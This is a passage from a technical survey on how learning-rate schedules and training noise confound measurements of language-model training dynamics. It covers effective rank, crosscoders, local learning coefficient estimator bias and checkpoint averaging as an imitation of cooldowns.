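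Effective rank measures how many directions such a matrix really uses. A matrix has a singular value σ for each of a set of perpendicular directions, which measures how strongly it acts along that direction. If p is each singular value's share of their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p · log p)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four has 70% of the total and the others have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6. Kulkarni and colleagues divide the effective rank by the largest possible rank, so 100% means the matrix uses all directions equally.

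They trained models of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 8 billion tokens each. For every size, they ran cosine schedules that ended at 0, 1% and 10% of the peak learning rate. The loss rose steadily with the final rate. Effective rank was about the same at 0 and 1%, and consistently higher at 10%.

The effect on rank was small, though. They show the values only in a graph, and in its caption they call the changes minimal. Their 4-million-parameter models with a loss of around 6.5 had effective ranks from about 10% to 80%, and batch size and weight decay affected rank much more than the final learning rate did. Across all 108 models, effective rank had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the loss. Once they controlled for training settings, this shrank to −0.13 in one table and −0.26 in another.

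Training noise doesn't obviously explain the higher rank. Larger batches reduce noise, but they raised effective rank too. (They also meant fewer steps, because the number of tokens was fixed.)

The effective rank of the last layer's hidden states fell as the final rate rose, and so did the average cosine similarity between rows of the unembedding matrix. Lower similarity means that the rows point in more different directions, although Kulkarni and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they converge. Neither the evenness of the unembedding rows across directions nor the similarity between hidden states showed a consistent trend. So the final rate can move two kinds of effective rank in opposite directions, and a late change in either one during a cosine run may partly reflect the schedule.

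In the same study, Kulkarni and colleagues also report that Pythia-14M's loss got worse near the end of training and the effective rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply. The learning rate schedule probably didn't cause this. They trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration, except for a different arrangement of the attention layers, and saw neither change, so a falling rate was evidently not enough to cause the collapse.

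### Three phases in the hidden states

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, applied the same kind of measure to hidden states. They ran 15,000 pieces of web text through each checkpoint, took the last layer's activity at the final token, and computed the effective rank of its covariance matrix from the eigenvalues. In Pythia and OLMo 2, the loss fell almost steadily, but the rank went through three phases:

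- It collapsed during "warmup", and the model produced repetitive text.
- It grew two- to threefold in an "entropy-seeking" phase, while the model's predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data.
- It shrank in a "compression-seeking" phase, when most of the improvement on factual questions took place.

The collapse coincides with the rise in the learning rate, as Li and colleagues note. The later shrinkage takes place while the rate is falling, which makes it the more worrying case. (Their table lists OLMo 2's schedule as linear, but the other sources agree on a cosine.)

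There is reason to doubt that the falling rate causes the compression. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a toy model with a fixed learning rate. The model needed only some tokens to be more common than others and fewer hidden dimensions than tokens, and the compression disappeared when they removed either condition. Because the model is linear, it doesn't show that Pythia's phases arose without the learning rate schedule, only that such phases can.

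The other reason to doubt that the compression is a schedule artefact is that Kulkarni's group found a higher effective rank in hidden states when the final learning rate was lower. Their models were small and they compared only finished runs, but the result suggests that annealing works against compression.

### Crosscoders across checkpoints

Effective rank gives one number for a whole layer. To follow individual features, researchers use crosscoders. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a single list of features for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activity x of every checkpoint c on the same text, computes one set of feature strengths f, and rebuilds each checkpoint's activity from them:

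rebuilt activity of c = D(c) · f + b(c)

D(c) holds one direction per feature and differs between checkpoints, while b(c) is a constant. Training also penalises the use of many features at once. A feature keeps the same number at every checkpoint, and it is absent from any checkpoint where its direction has almost no length.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and a third model. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on verb agreement or the layer's activity changed most. The learning rates at these checkpoints, worked out from the published schedules on the assumption of a linear warmup, are far apart:

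| Model | Tokens | Learning rate, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million | 4% |
| | 1 billion | 36% |
| | 4 billion | 100% |
| | 286 billion | 10% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion | 10% |
| | 4 billion | 19% |
| | 33 billion | almost 100% |
| | 3 trillion | 10% |

In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, a period that includes most of the warmup. In both models, the learning rate falls tenfold over the last comparison. OLMo-1B's activity kept changing over that span, although its accuracy had mostly levelled off. Either slow learning or annealing could produce this pattern.

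Bayazit and colleagues measured when a feature matters by estimating how much deleting it would hurt the model's choice of verb form at each checkpoint, then dividing each estimate by the total across checkpoints. At 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a Pythia feature for plural nouns that refer to people scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

The fragility that comes with a lower learning rate could bias these shares towards the end of training. If every deletion did twice as much damage at the last checkpoint, a feature that matters equally at all three would score 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The preposition feature's score of 0.99 is far above 0.50, so general fragility can't explain it, but fragility could well affect the features with less lopsided scores.

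### The end of the warmup

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of to activations. In three Pythia models, the rows reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, around 1% of the way through training. The learning-rate warmup ends within that window, at step 1,430. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

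To test whether the learning rate was responsible, they trained four models with 31 million parameters. Three differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. The median step at which a feature peaked was 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, 64 at the normal rate and 32 at four times the normal rate. In the fourth model they halved the warmup, and the median stayed at 64.

They conclude that the timing depends on the matrix's own learning rate but not on the length of the warmup. The evidence that warmup length doesn't matter is weak. Halving the length of a linear warmup doubles the rate at every early step. If a fourfold increase in the rate makes the peak come in half as many steps, a twofold increase should bring it forward by a factor of only about 1.4, which is too little to detect reliably when the early checkpoints are a factor of two apart.

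The timing matters because behaviour depends on the unembedding matrix. At step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's hidden states could classify subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's accuracy in choosing verb forms was still at chance. In the small models, a lower learning rate for the unembedding matrix prolonged a similar gap, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. This learning rate can therefore affect when a behaviour appears while hardly changing the final loss.

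### Compressing the differences between checkpoints

The schedule is also reflected in how much disk space the checkpoints need. *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) compressed each Pythia-70M checkpoint by storing only its difference from the checkpoint saved 1,000 steps earlier. Over the 143 differences, the compressed size fell from 83.5% to 51.6% of the original.

That saves 5.1 of the 16 bits in each weight. Making every change ten times smaller would save about log₂(10) = 3.3 bits, so the fall in the learning rate could account for most of the saving. The rest presumably comes from the unusually large changes at the start of training and any growth in the weights.

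A related measure is how much of the uncertainty about the size of a weight's change is explained by the weight's magnitude. This share follows the learning rate schedule less closely. It rose from 8.1% to 29.0%, but almost entirely after step 70,000, when the learning rate had already fallen to 57% of its peak. The delay may come from a threshold in how computers store numbers. The gaps between neighbouring values are wider for large numbers, so once the updates are small enough, large weights stop changing while small ones still move.

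In Pythia-1.4B, the sizes grew by 0.42 to 0.55 bits per weight each time the gap between checkpoints doubled, from 1,000 up to 10,000 steps. When the gap doubles, a weight moving steadily in one direction would go twice as far and need one more bit, while a weight on a random walk would go √2 times as far and need half a bit more. Most of the movement of individual weights on this timescale therefore looks random, even though the model is learning. A falling learning rate shrinks this movement, so less change between late checkpoints is as weak a sign of settling here as it was on OpenCoder's cooldown branch.

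### The nearly constant stretch

A cosine schedule barely lowers the learning rate at first, so researchers can compare early checkpoints with little confounding from the rate. Nakatsuka and Kubo did this to study why later OLMo 2 checkpoints are slower to relearn a vocabulary. They replaced the 1B model's input embedding table, which gives each token its first vector, with random numbers, reset the unembedding matrix to zero, and trained both for 300 updates with the rest of the model frozen. After this retraining, the loss was 0.108 nats higher for the checkpoint from step 100,000 than for the one from step 40,000, and 0.221 nats higher for the one from step 300,000. The pretraining rate fell by only 3% between steps 100,000 and 300,000, so it can't explain why the gap grew.

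Nakatsuka and Kubo trace the lag to weight decay, which OLMo 2 applies to almost everything except the input table, so the table kept growing. Its typical entry went from 0.068 to 0.153 between steps 40,000 and 300,000, and updates of the same size therefore changed the table relatively less, as with OpenCoder's growing matrices. The later layers had also adapted to the statistics of the old rows. After correction for both effects, the older checkpoints were 0.08 to 0.12 nats ahead, or about level if each checkpoint used its best learning rate.

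After step 300,000, the pretraining learning rate fell substantially. The lag reached 0.375 nats by the end, and the size of the table no longer explained the part of the lag it had explained before. The paper mentions sharper minima at low learning rates as a known source of fragility and limits its explanation to the period when the rate was nearly constant.

Their formula for decayed weights shows how directly a schedule can alter geometry. If noise dominates the updates, the typical size of a weight settles near

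√(η / 2λ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1 this is 0.045, and between steps 70,000 and 300,000 the 1B model's main weight matrices were at 80% to 98% of about that value. At 18.6% of the peak rate, the formula gives a size 57% smaller. Any measurement that depends on the size of the weights could then drift through the second half of a cosine run without the model learning anything.

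The flat start of a cosine can also serve as the constant-rate phase of a WSD run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes retraining OLMo-2-1B with experimental changes to its data. The run followed the original learning-rate schedule for 90,000 steps, then lowered the rate to zero over another 10,000. For a fair comparison, the original model's checkpoint from step 90,000 was given the same cooldown. In Pythia, such a cooldown would have to start much earlier, because the rate stays within 5% of its peak only until about step 23,000.

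## The local learning coefficient on weights that are not at a minimum

Researchers can compute an effective rank or fit a crosscoder at any point in training, but the local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined only at a local minimum of the loss. At a high learning rate, noise keeps the weights away from a minimum. Researchers estimate the LLC on such checkpoints anyway, and the estimates are probably too low, by an amount that depends on both the training noise and the estimator's settings.

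### An exponent for volume

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LLC as a measure of how complex a trained network is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weights compute the same function.

Take a local minimum w* and all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V that these weights fill. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, the volume follows

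V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. If λ is 3, halving ε cuts the volume to an eighth, so picking out the region takes three more bits of information.

For a single weight with loss hw²/2, the loss stays within ε of its minimum as long as w is within √(2ε/h) of zero. That width grows as ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. A network with d independent directions like this has an LLC of d/2. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing, and one in which the loss grows as w⁴ adds 1/4. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of directions in which the loss changes.

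The curvature h affects the size of the volume but not the exponent. Doubling every curvature therefore leaves the LLC unchanged in theory, although it does change the estimates.

### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights from around w* and check how much worse they are:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

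The sampler visits weights w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

Here n is the number of data points and β is an inverse temperature, for which the theoretically recommended value is 1/log n. Only the product nβ matters, and a larger value concentrates the samples more strongly at low loss. The localization strength γ sets how strongly the sampler is pulled back toward w*. Along a direction in which the loss is flat, only this pull limits the samples, and they spread out with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, or 0.1 when γ is 100.

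To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is close to ordinary training with noise added on purpose. With step size s, one step is

new w = w − (s/2) · (nβ · gradient + γ · (w − w*)) + Gaussian noise of variance s

Each sampling step computes the gradient on a single batch, so it takes about as much compute as a training step. Lau and colleagues recommend discarding the samples drawn before the loss levels off. In several of their experiments, they kept only the last 10% of samples.

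The estimator was tested on deep linear networks, which consist only of matrix multiplications, because their exact learning coefficients are known from theory. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights, even when SGD had found the minimum and the experimenters had not chosen it.

The linear networks were an easy case, though, because their training targets were the exact outputs of another linear network with the same layers. At the best weights, the error on every example is zero, so every batch has zero gradient and SGD can converge fully at a constant learning rate. A language model can't predict its text perfectly, so its gradients stay noisy. The linear networks therefore don't test how that noise affects the estimator.

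### One weight, slightly off

The effect of the noise is easy to work out for one weight. The formula below is a special case of the one Cai (2026) derives in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. The numbers are made up for illustration.

Let the loss be hw²/2 again, but suppose that training noise has left the checkpoint at w = δ instead of at zero. The loss pulls the samples towards zero, and the spring pulls them towards δ. Write A for nβh + γ, the combined strength of the two pulls. The samples then have a Gaussian distribution with mean γδ/A and variance 1/A. Their average loss is h/2 times the sum of the squared mean and the variance. Subtracting the checkpoint's own loss, hδ²/2, and multiplying by nβ gives

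λ̂ = nβh/(2A) − (nβhδ²/2) · (1 − γ²/A²)

The first term is the estimate at the minimum. It is nearly 1/2 when nβh is much larger than γ and nearly 0 when nβh is much smaller, so the estimator roughly counts the directions whose curvature exceeds γ/nβ. The second term is a bias caused by the displacement.

Suppose that nβh and γ are both 100. At the minimum, the estimate is 0.25. At a displacement of 0.1, it is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, although a volume exponent can't be negative. The estimate is negative because the sampler has moved to weights with lower loss, on average, than the checkpoint it started from.

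If γ is weak, γ²/A² is close to zero and the bias is nβ times hδ²/2. But hδ²/2 is just the excess loss of the checkpoint. So

bias ≈ nβ × excess loss

and two researchers with the same checkpoint but different values of nβ will get different biases.

A stronger spring seems like the obvious remedy, since it stops the sampler from drifting away. It does shrink the bias, but it shrinks the first term as well. Dividing one by the other gives

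bias / estimate at the minimum = nβhδ² · (1 + γ/A)

The relative error is nβhδ² when the localizing spring is very weak and twice that when it is very strong, so strong localization makes the error worse, at least for a quadratic loss.

Lowering nβ works better. With nβh at 10 instead of 100 and everything else the same, the estimate is 0.045 at the minimum and 0.037 at a displacement of 0.1, which is only 19% too low. However, the estimator then detects only the steepest directions.

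### A language model that never had a cooldown

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the LLC to divide training into stages. One of the paper's two models is a language model with two attention layers and 3.4 million weights. It was trained on about 5 billion tokens over 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.001, so all of its checkpoints are unannealed.

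They smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and looked for plateaus, places where its slope against the logarithm of the step number is close to zero. The plateaus separate five stages:

| Steps | Change in LLC | Change in loss | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | +26.4 | −2.33 | which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | +22.5 | −1.22 | common short sequences of tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | −0.18 | attention to the previous token |
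| 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | −0.40 | induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | −0.34 | no clear change found |

Hoogland and colleagues used separate measurements to identify what the model had learned. One was how strongly an attention head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token. The match between those measurements and the plateaus is the main evidence that the stages are real. The first four stages also appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. The last stage split further in three of the five runs, but the researchers draw no conclusions from that because the estimates are noisy late in training.

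They acknowledge that checkpoints are typically not at a minimum. They defend using the estimator anyway, partly because others had done the same. Lau's group had recovered the right values for networks trained with SGD, and in 2023 Chen and colleagues had found sensible results throughout the training of small autoencoders. They also argue that their own estimates were stable as long as γ was large enough. They call it surprising that the method works far from any minimum, and suggest that it may be measuring the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the current weights.

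Stability is a weaker property than accuracy. In the quadratic example, a strong spring gives perfectly reproducible estimates with a larger relative bias.

### How large the bias is

Dividing an LLC estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss during sampling. An excess loss from training noise matters if it is sizeable compared with that rise, which varies enormously between studies:

| Network | nβ | LLC estimate | Average rise in loss |
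|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | about 22 | about 58 | 2.7 nats |
| Digit classifier with 1.9 million weights (Lau and colleagues) | about 5,450 | about 1,000 | 0.18 nats |
| Digit classifier after 100 epochs (Cai) | 10,000 | 373 | 0.037 nats |

In the first row, 58 is the sum of the changes over the five stages, assuming that the estimate started near zero. The value of nβ is 22, based on the settings that Lau and colleagues list for the same kind of network (β = 1/log(100) and a batch size of 100) and counting n as one batch. In the second row, nβ follows from the recommended β and 60,000 training images.

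Suppose that training noise adds 0.1 nats to the loss of the language model, close to the largest change that annealing made to the best losses in the Steerling study. The bias is then at most 2.2, or 4% of the final LLC. The same excess loss would take 545 off the second estimate and would make the third one clearly negative. (The digit classifiers had very low training losses by the end, so in practice they had much less excess loss to begin with.)

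This is fairly reassuring for the language model, because the two large increases at the start are far bigger than the plausible bias. The noise should also stay at about the same level once it has built up at a constant learning rate, and a constant bias doesn't change where the plateaus are.

The small changes are less certain. An increase of only 0.07 nats in the excess loss would be enough to produce a fall of 1.57, as in the third stage, and this might happen if the new attention heads made the gradients noisier. All five runs had a third stage, which rules out chance but not bias, since a bias would also recur in every run.

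Early in training, the weights are not so much bouncing around a minimum as heading down a slope, and this causes a bias too. If the spring dominates, the bias from a slope is about

(nβ)² · ‖gradient‖² / γ

which Cai shows is exact for a loss that is a straight slope. With nβ at 22 and γ at 100, it comes to 4.7 times the squared length of the gradient. A researcher can check this by computing the gradient at the checkpoint over a large sample of text, which takes much less compute than SGLD does.

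The result also depends on γ, which Hoogland and colleagues give as 100 for this model in the text of an appendix but as 200 in a table of settings. Doubling γ halves the bias from a slope, according to the formula.

### A learning rate that rises and then falls

The other model that Hoogland and colleagues studied is a transformer with about 52,000 weights that learns linear regression from examples in its input. They trained it for 500,000 steps, increasing the learning rate linearly for the first half and decreasing it linearly for the second.

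| Steps | Learning rate | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | rising | +21.4 |
| 1,000–40,000 | rising | +149 |
| 40,000–126,000 | rising | −12.3 |
| 126,000–320,000 | rising until 250,000, then falling | −44.1 |
| 320,000–500,000 | falling from 72% of the peak | +3.56 |

The LLC fell mostly while the learning rate was rising and rose again while the learning rate was falling. Bias from training noise would produce this pattern, but so would weights that lie in flatter regions of the loss landscape when the learning rate is high.

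Hoogland and colleagues have another explanation for the fall. During these stages, many of the scaling weights in the model's normalization layers went to zero, which left other weights with no effect on the output and would lower the true LLC. This is a good explanation because they observed the weights going to zero, but they caution that it may not account for the whole decrease. The changing learning rate could also have contributed.

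The last stage is the closest thing in this study to an LLC measurement across a cooldown. The LLC increased by 3.56, which is in the expected direction but only about 3% of its final value. The increase is also smaller than the standard deviation between estimates with different random seeds, which averaged 4.2 over training. The test loss fell by only 0.029 in this stage, so there can't have been much excess loss left to remove. The model's task is also very different from a language model's, and its learning rate fell over 250,000 steps.

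The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the Hessian trace, both measures of curvature, started to fall at around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. They began to rise again at around step 120,000, although the learning rate kept increasing for another 130,000 steps. So in this model, curvature didn't consistently fall as the learning rate rose or move with the LLC.

The LLC estimate can diverge from the usual Hessian measures partly because the top eigenvalues dominate those measures. In the formula for one weight, a direction whose curvature is already far above γ/nβ contributes about 1/2 to the estimate, even if its curvature keeps growing. Sharpening in the steepest directions could therefore leave the LLC estimate almost unchanged.

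### Higher learning rates and lower estimates

More direct evidence comes from runs that differ only in the learning rate. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, at five constant learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2. Each run lasted 30,000 steps and was repeated with five random seeds. They estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps, always with the same SGLD settings. Higher learning rates gave a lower LLC and better test accuracy. Smaller batches and more momentum had the same effect.

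They interpret this as a preference for simpler networks. But all three changes also make training noisier, and more noise makes the bias more negative. The displacement could have produced the same ordering even if the networks had been equally complex.

The bias from excess loss probably isn't the main cause at the end of these runs, because the training loss fell to about zero in most of them. A checkpoint's excess loss can't be larger than its loss, so with an nβ of around 5,000, the bias is at most about 5 when the training loss is 0.001. The bias could have been much larger earlier in the runs, when the loss was higher.

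A different problem is that a near-zero loss can lower the LLC estimate. When a classifier gives the right answer a probability close to 1, small changes to its weights hardly affect the cross-entropy, so the loss surface around those weights is very flat. If the runs at higher learning rates had reached near-zero loss sooner, they would have had lower LLC estimates for that reason. This flatness is still a real property of the weights, but "simpler" may not be the best word for it.

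Some of the ResNet estimates were negative, and some SGLD chains diverged. Lau and colleagues removed both by hand and report that they were too rare to change the curves. Doing the same on unannealed language models requires more care, because if the bias varies between checkpoints, dropping the negative estimates removes the ones the bias affected most and makes the average of the rest look more reasonable than it should.

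For negative estimates, they recommend a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ. They add that the first two risk exploring too little, and that too large a γ can leave the loss with no influence on the sampler. All three changes keep the sampler closer to the checkpoint, which hides the negative estimates but doesn't move the checkpoint to a minimum.

### An estimator without a reference loss

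The trouble comes from subtracting the loss at w*, which is too high if w* isn't at a minimum. In 2019 Imai proposed an estimator that avoids the subtraction. It uses the spread of the losses that the sampler meets instead of their average height:

λ̂ = (nβ)² · variance of the loss over the sampled weights

Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance of the losses, so the estimate doesn't require knowing the loss at the minimum. At a minimum, the estimate agrees with the usual estimator in the limit of large nβ.

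Cai addresses the problem of noise in the measured losses. Researchers measure each sample's loss on batches of data, so the losses vary even when the weights stay the same, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies this variation. In one test on a quadratic loss, nβ was 10,000 and each loss was an average of 64 measurements with a noise of 0.002. The measurement noise added 6.25 to an estimate that should have been about 0.55.

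Cai corrects for measurement noise by measuring the loss several times at each sampled point, estimating the noise variance from the scatter, and subtracting it from the total variance. In the quadratic test, this lowered the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58.

Cai then trained five small networks to classify handwritten digits and applied both kinds of estimator along the way, including at early checkpoints that were nowhere near a minimum:

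| Epoch | Training loss | Usual estimate | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

The usual estimate was negative on average until epoch 8. At epoch 1, the sampled weights had an average loss 0.32 nats lower than the checkpoint's. The estimate multiplies this difference by nβ, which was 10,000, so it came out at about −3,200.

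Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks, but the corrected variance rose. Measurement noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40, enough to hide the rise. Researchers who estimate an LLC from variances therefore need to correct for this noise, whether or not their checkpoints are annealed.

The variance estimator has a bias from displacement too, but in the opposite direction. On a slope, a sampler that moves back and forth meets a wider range of losses, which increases the variance. For the single displaced weight, the variance estimate works out as

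½ · (nβh/A)² + (nβh)² · γ²δ²/A³

When nβh and γ are both 100, the estimate is 0.125 at the minimum and 0.25 at a displacement of 0.1. Removing the reference loss turns an underestimate into an overestimate.

The corrected estimates also depend heavily on how far the sampler can move. Cai repeated the measurements with four widths, the largest eight times the smallest. At epoch 40, the average estimate ranged from 65 to 840. The rise between epochs 40 and 100 was more robust, appearing in 19 of 20 combinations of network and width. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic at a stated scale and doesn't claim that it equals the LLC. It seems right to treat the usual estimator's results on unannealed checkpoints the same way.

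### What a cooldown should do to the estimate

No one seems to have published LLC estimates for a language model before and after a cooldown, or for averaged weights. The closest result is from the regression transformer, and it was too small to interpret.

The usual estimate would probably rise during a cooldown, for two reasons. The noise shrinks, which would improve the measurement by removing a negative bias. The model itself would also change, because curvature increases when the learning rate falls, at least in the models where researchers have measured it, and more directions then exceed γ/nβ.

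The two kinds of estimator together can help to tell these apart. For the single weight, with nβh starting at 100 and γ fixed at 100:

| | Usual estimate | Variance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced by 0.1 | −0.125 | 0.250 |
| At the minimum | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| At the minimum, with twice the curvature | 0.333 | 0.222 |

Losing the displacement raises the usual estimate and lowers the variance estimate, while higher curvature raises both. If both estimates rise during a cooldown, the lost displacement can't be the whole explanation.

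Cai's networks show both patterns, although Cai compared epochs, not learning rates. From epoch 1 to epoch 40, the usual estimate rose and the corrected variance fell, as expected if the weights were coming down off a slope. From epoch 40 to epoch 100 both rose, which suggests increasing curvature. But when Cai tried to remove the part of the variance due to the slope, the remainder rose in only two of the five networks and the result changed a lot with the width, so it is unclear whether curvature caused the later rise.

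Cooldown branches of different lengths would be a better test. The factor 1 − γ²/A² is close to zero in flat directions, so most of the bias comes from steep ones, and the weights settle along those within a short cooldown. Sharpening may take longer. In SmolLM3, a cooldown of about 1,000 steps did not change the estimated sharpness. If the LLC estimate jumped at the start of a cooldown and then levelled off, the more likely cause would be the loss of bias. Increasing curvature would be more likely if the estimate kept climbing after the loss had nearly stopped falling.

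The LLC could also be measured on an average of constant-rate checkpoints. Averaging reduces the displacement, but Catalan-Tatjer's group found signs that it leads to flatter regions than annealing does. The average's LLC would therefore differ from that of the raw checkpoints mostly because of the bias, and from that of the annealed model mostly because of curvature, provided that the average and the annealed model had about the same loss.

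Such an experiment would have to use the same nβ throughout. Repeating it with a lower nβ would be a useful check, because the relative bias should shrink. With a fixed localization strength γ, the estimate could rise just because weight decay had shrunk the weights as the learning rate fell. Cai ties the width of the sampled region to the size of the checkpoint's weights, which at least keeps the relative disturbance constant.

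As a rough guess, curvature would affect the estimate more than bias at the settings used for the two-layer language model. An excess loss of 0.1 nats would bias the LLC estimate by at most 2.2. If γ dominates in most directions, the estimate at a minimum is about nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian. In the one-billion-parameter models of Yano's group, the trace was two to three times as large in models whose learning rate had fallen. If the LLC grew in proportion, an estimate of 58 would rise to between 116 and 174. This extrapolates from a quadratic to samples whose loss is 2.7 nats above the checkpoint's, so the real increase could easily be much smaller.

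Until someone measures the bias from using weights that are not at a minimum, LLC estimates from a run with a constant learning rate are best compared with each other, using identical settings. In a run with a cosine schedule, even these comparisons need further checks, because the bias shrinks and the curvature may grow as the learning rate falls.

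## Warmup-Stable-Merge: how an average of checkpoints imitates a decay

Training noise biases LLC estimates, and averaging saved checkpoints reduces that noise with the least compute. Tian, Wang and colleagues showed in *WSM* (2025) that such an average rescales the updates of a constant-rate run much as a falling learning rate would. In their recipe, Warmup-Stable and Merge, the developer keeps the rate constant after warmup and averages recent checkpoints to get a finished model. According to *ScheduleFree+* (2026), the idea comes from optimization theory of around 1990, and Izmailov and colleagues brought it into deep learning in 2018 as stochastic weight averaging. Developers now also use averages to judge a run's progress without separate cooldowns, as Nvidia did for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

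### A weighted sum of updates

A checkpoint is an earlier checkpoint plus all the updates since then. Let θ(0), θ(1) and so on up to θ(k) be successive checkpoints, and let u(i) be the change from θ(i − 1) to θ(i). Then

θ(j) = θ(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(j)

Now average the checkpoints with weights c(0) to c(k) that add up to 1. Update i is part of checkpoint i and all later ones, so its weight in the average is the sum of their weights:

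average = θ(0) + w(1) · u(1) + … + w(k) · u(k), where w(i) = c(i) + c(i + 1) + … + c(k)

With five equally weighted checkpoints, four of the five contain the first update, three contain the second, and so on. The four updates therefore get weights of 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, like the learning rates in a linear cooldown.

Tian and colleagues' theorem runs the calculation backwards, from a desired cooldown to the averaging weights:

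- c(k) = w(k)
- c(j) = w(j) − w(j + 1) for the checkpoints in between
- c(0) = 1 − w(1)

The averaging weights are unique, and none is negative if the cooldown starts at or below the full rate and never rises. For the square-root cooldown that Hägele and colleagues favoured, w(i) = 1 − √(i/5), the weights of the five checkpoints, from oldest to newest, are 44.7%, 18.5%, 14.2%, 12.0% and 10.6%. The oldest gets almost half because this cooldown cuts the rate steeply at the start.

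If the identity is a good guide, cooldown shapes that work well should also make good averages. Tian and colleagues tested this on Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion parameters. The average benchmark score was 64.06 with square-root weights, 63.95 with equal weights and 63.01 with an EMA. The first two are too close to rank, but the EMA's lower score fits the theory, because an EMA imitates a cooldown that starts late. (Tian and colleagues call the EMA's curve convex and the square-root curve concave. In standard usage it is the other way round.)

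### What an EMA imitates

An EMA with factor α updates itself at every step:

new average = α · old average + (1 − α) · current weights

The weights from m steps ago therefore make up (1 − α)α^m of the average. Adding these shares from m steps ago up to the present gives the weight of the update made m steps ago:

1 − α^(m + 1)

With α = 0.99, the EMA includes 1% of the latest update, half of the update from 69 steps ago, and 95% of the update from 300 steps ago. It therefore resembles a run that kept its learning rate nearly constant and cut it over the last few hundred steps. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a report on an image generator, calls this a "late-drop" profile.

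The usual figure for an EMA's effective window is 1/(1 − α), which is 100 steps here. However, *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) counts all the tokens that keep more than 1% influence, which would make the window about 460 steps. The window also depends on how often the average is updated. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) updated its averages only every 16 steps, so a factor of 0.998 gave a window of 8,000 steps instead of 500.

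An EMA with a fixed factor averages over a shrinking share of the run as training goes on. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) changes the factor so that the half-life stays at about 4% of the training so far. Its experiments kept five EMAs with different half-lives, and each EMA needed its own copy of the model. A developer has to choose these settings before training, whereas anyone with saved checkpoints can try different averaging weights afterwards.

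### How much noise an average removes

The noisy quadratic gives a rough idea of what each kind of average achieves. These are the variances of the weight for η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, as before:

| | Steep direction, h = 1 | Flat direction, h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 0.053 | 5.0 |
| Mean of 1,000 consecutive steps | 0.001 | 3.7 |
| EMA with α = 0.998 | 0.001 | 3.3 |
| Mean of 10 checkpoints, 100 steps apart | 0.005 | 3.7 |
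| Mean of 10 checkpoints, 10,000 steps apart | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Linear cooldown over 1,000 steps | 0.004 | 3.7 |

A window of 1,000 steps contains dozens of nearly independent positions in the steep direction, and their errors cancel when averaged. In the flat direction, the same window is only one relaxation time long, so little of the error cancels. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) makes the same point about averages in general, which improve slowly until the positions have become unrelated.

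For a window of N steps that is much longer than the relaxation time, the variance of the mean is about

σ² / (h²N)

The learning rate drops out because a higher rate makes each position noisier but also makes successive positions less alike, and in this model the two effects cancel. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) calls this a somewhat surprising property of averaging. If the averaging window is long enough, a high constant rate therefore does less harm than the noise in a single checkpoint suggests.

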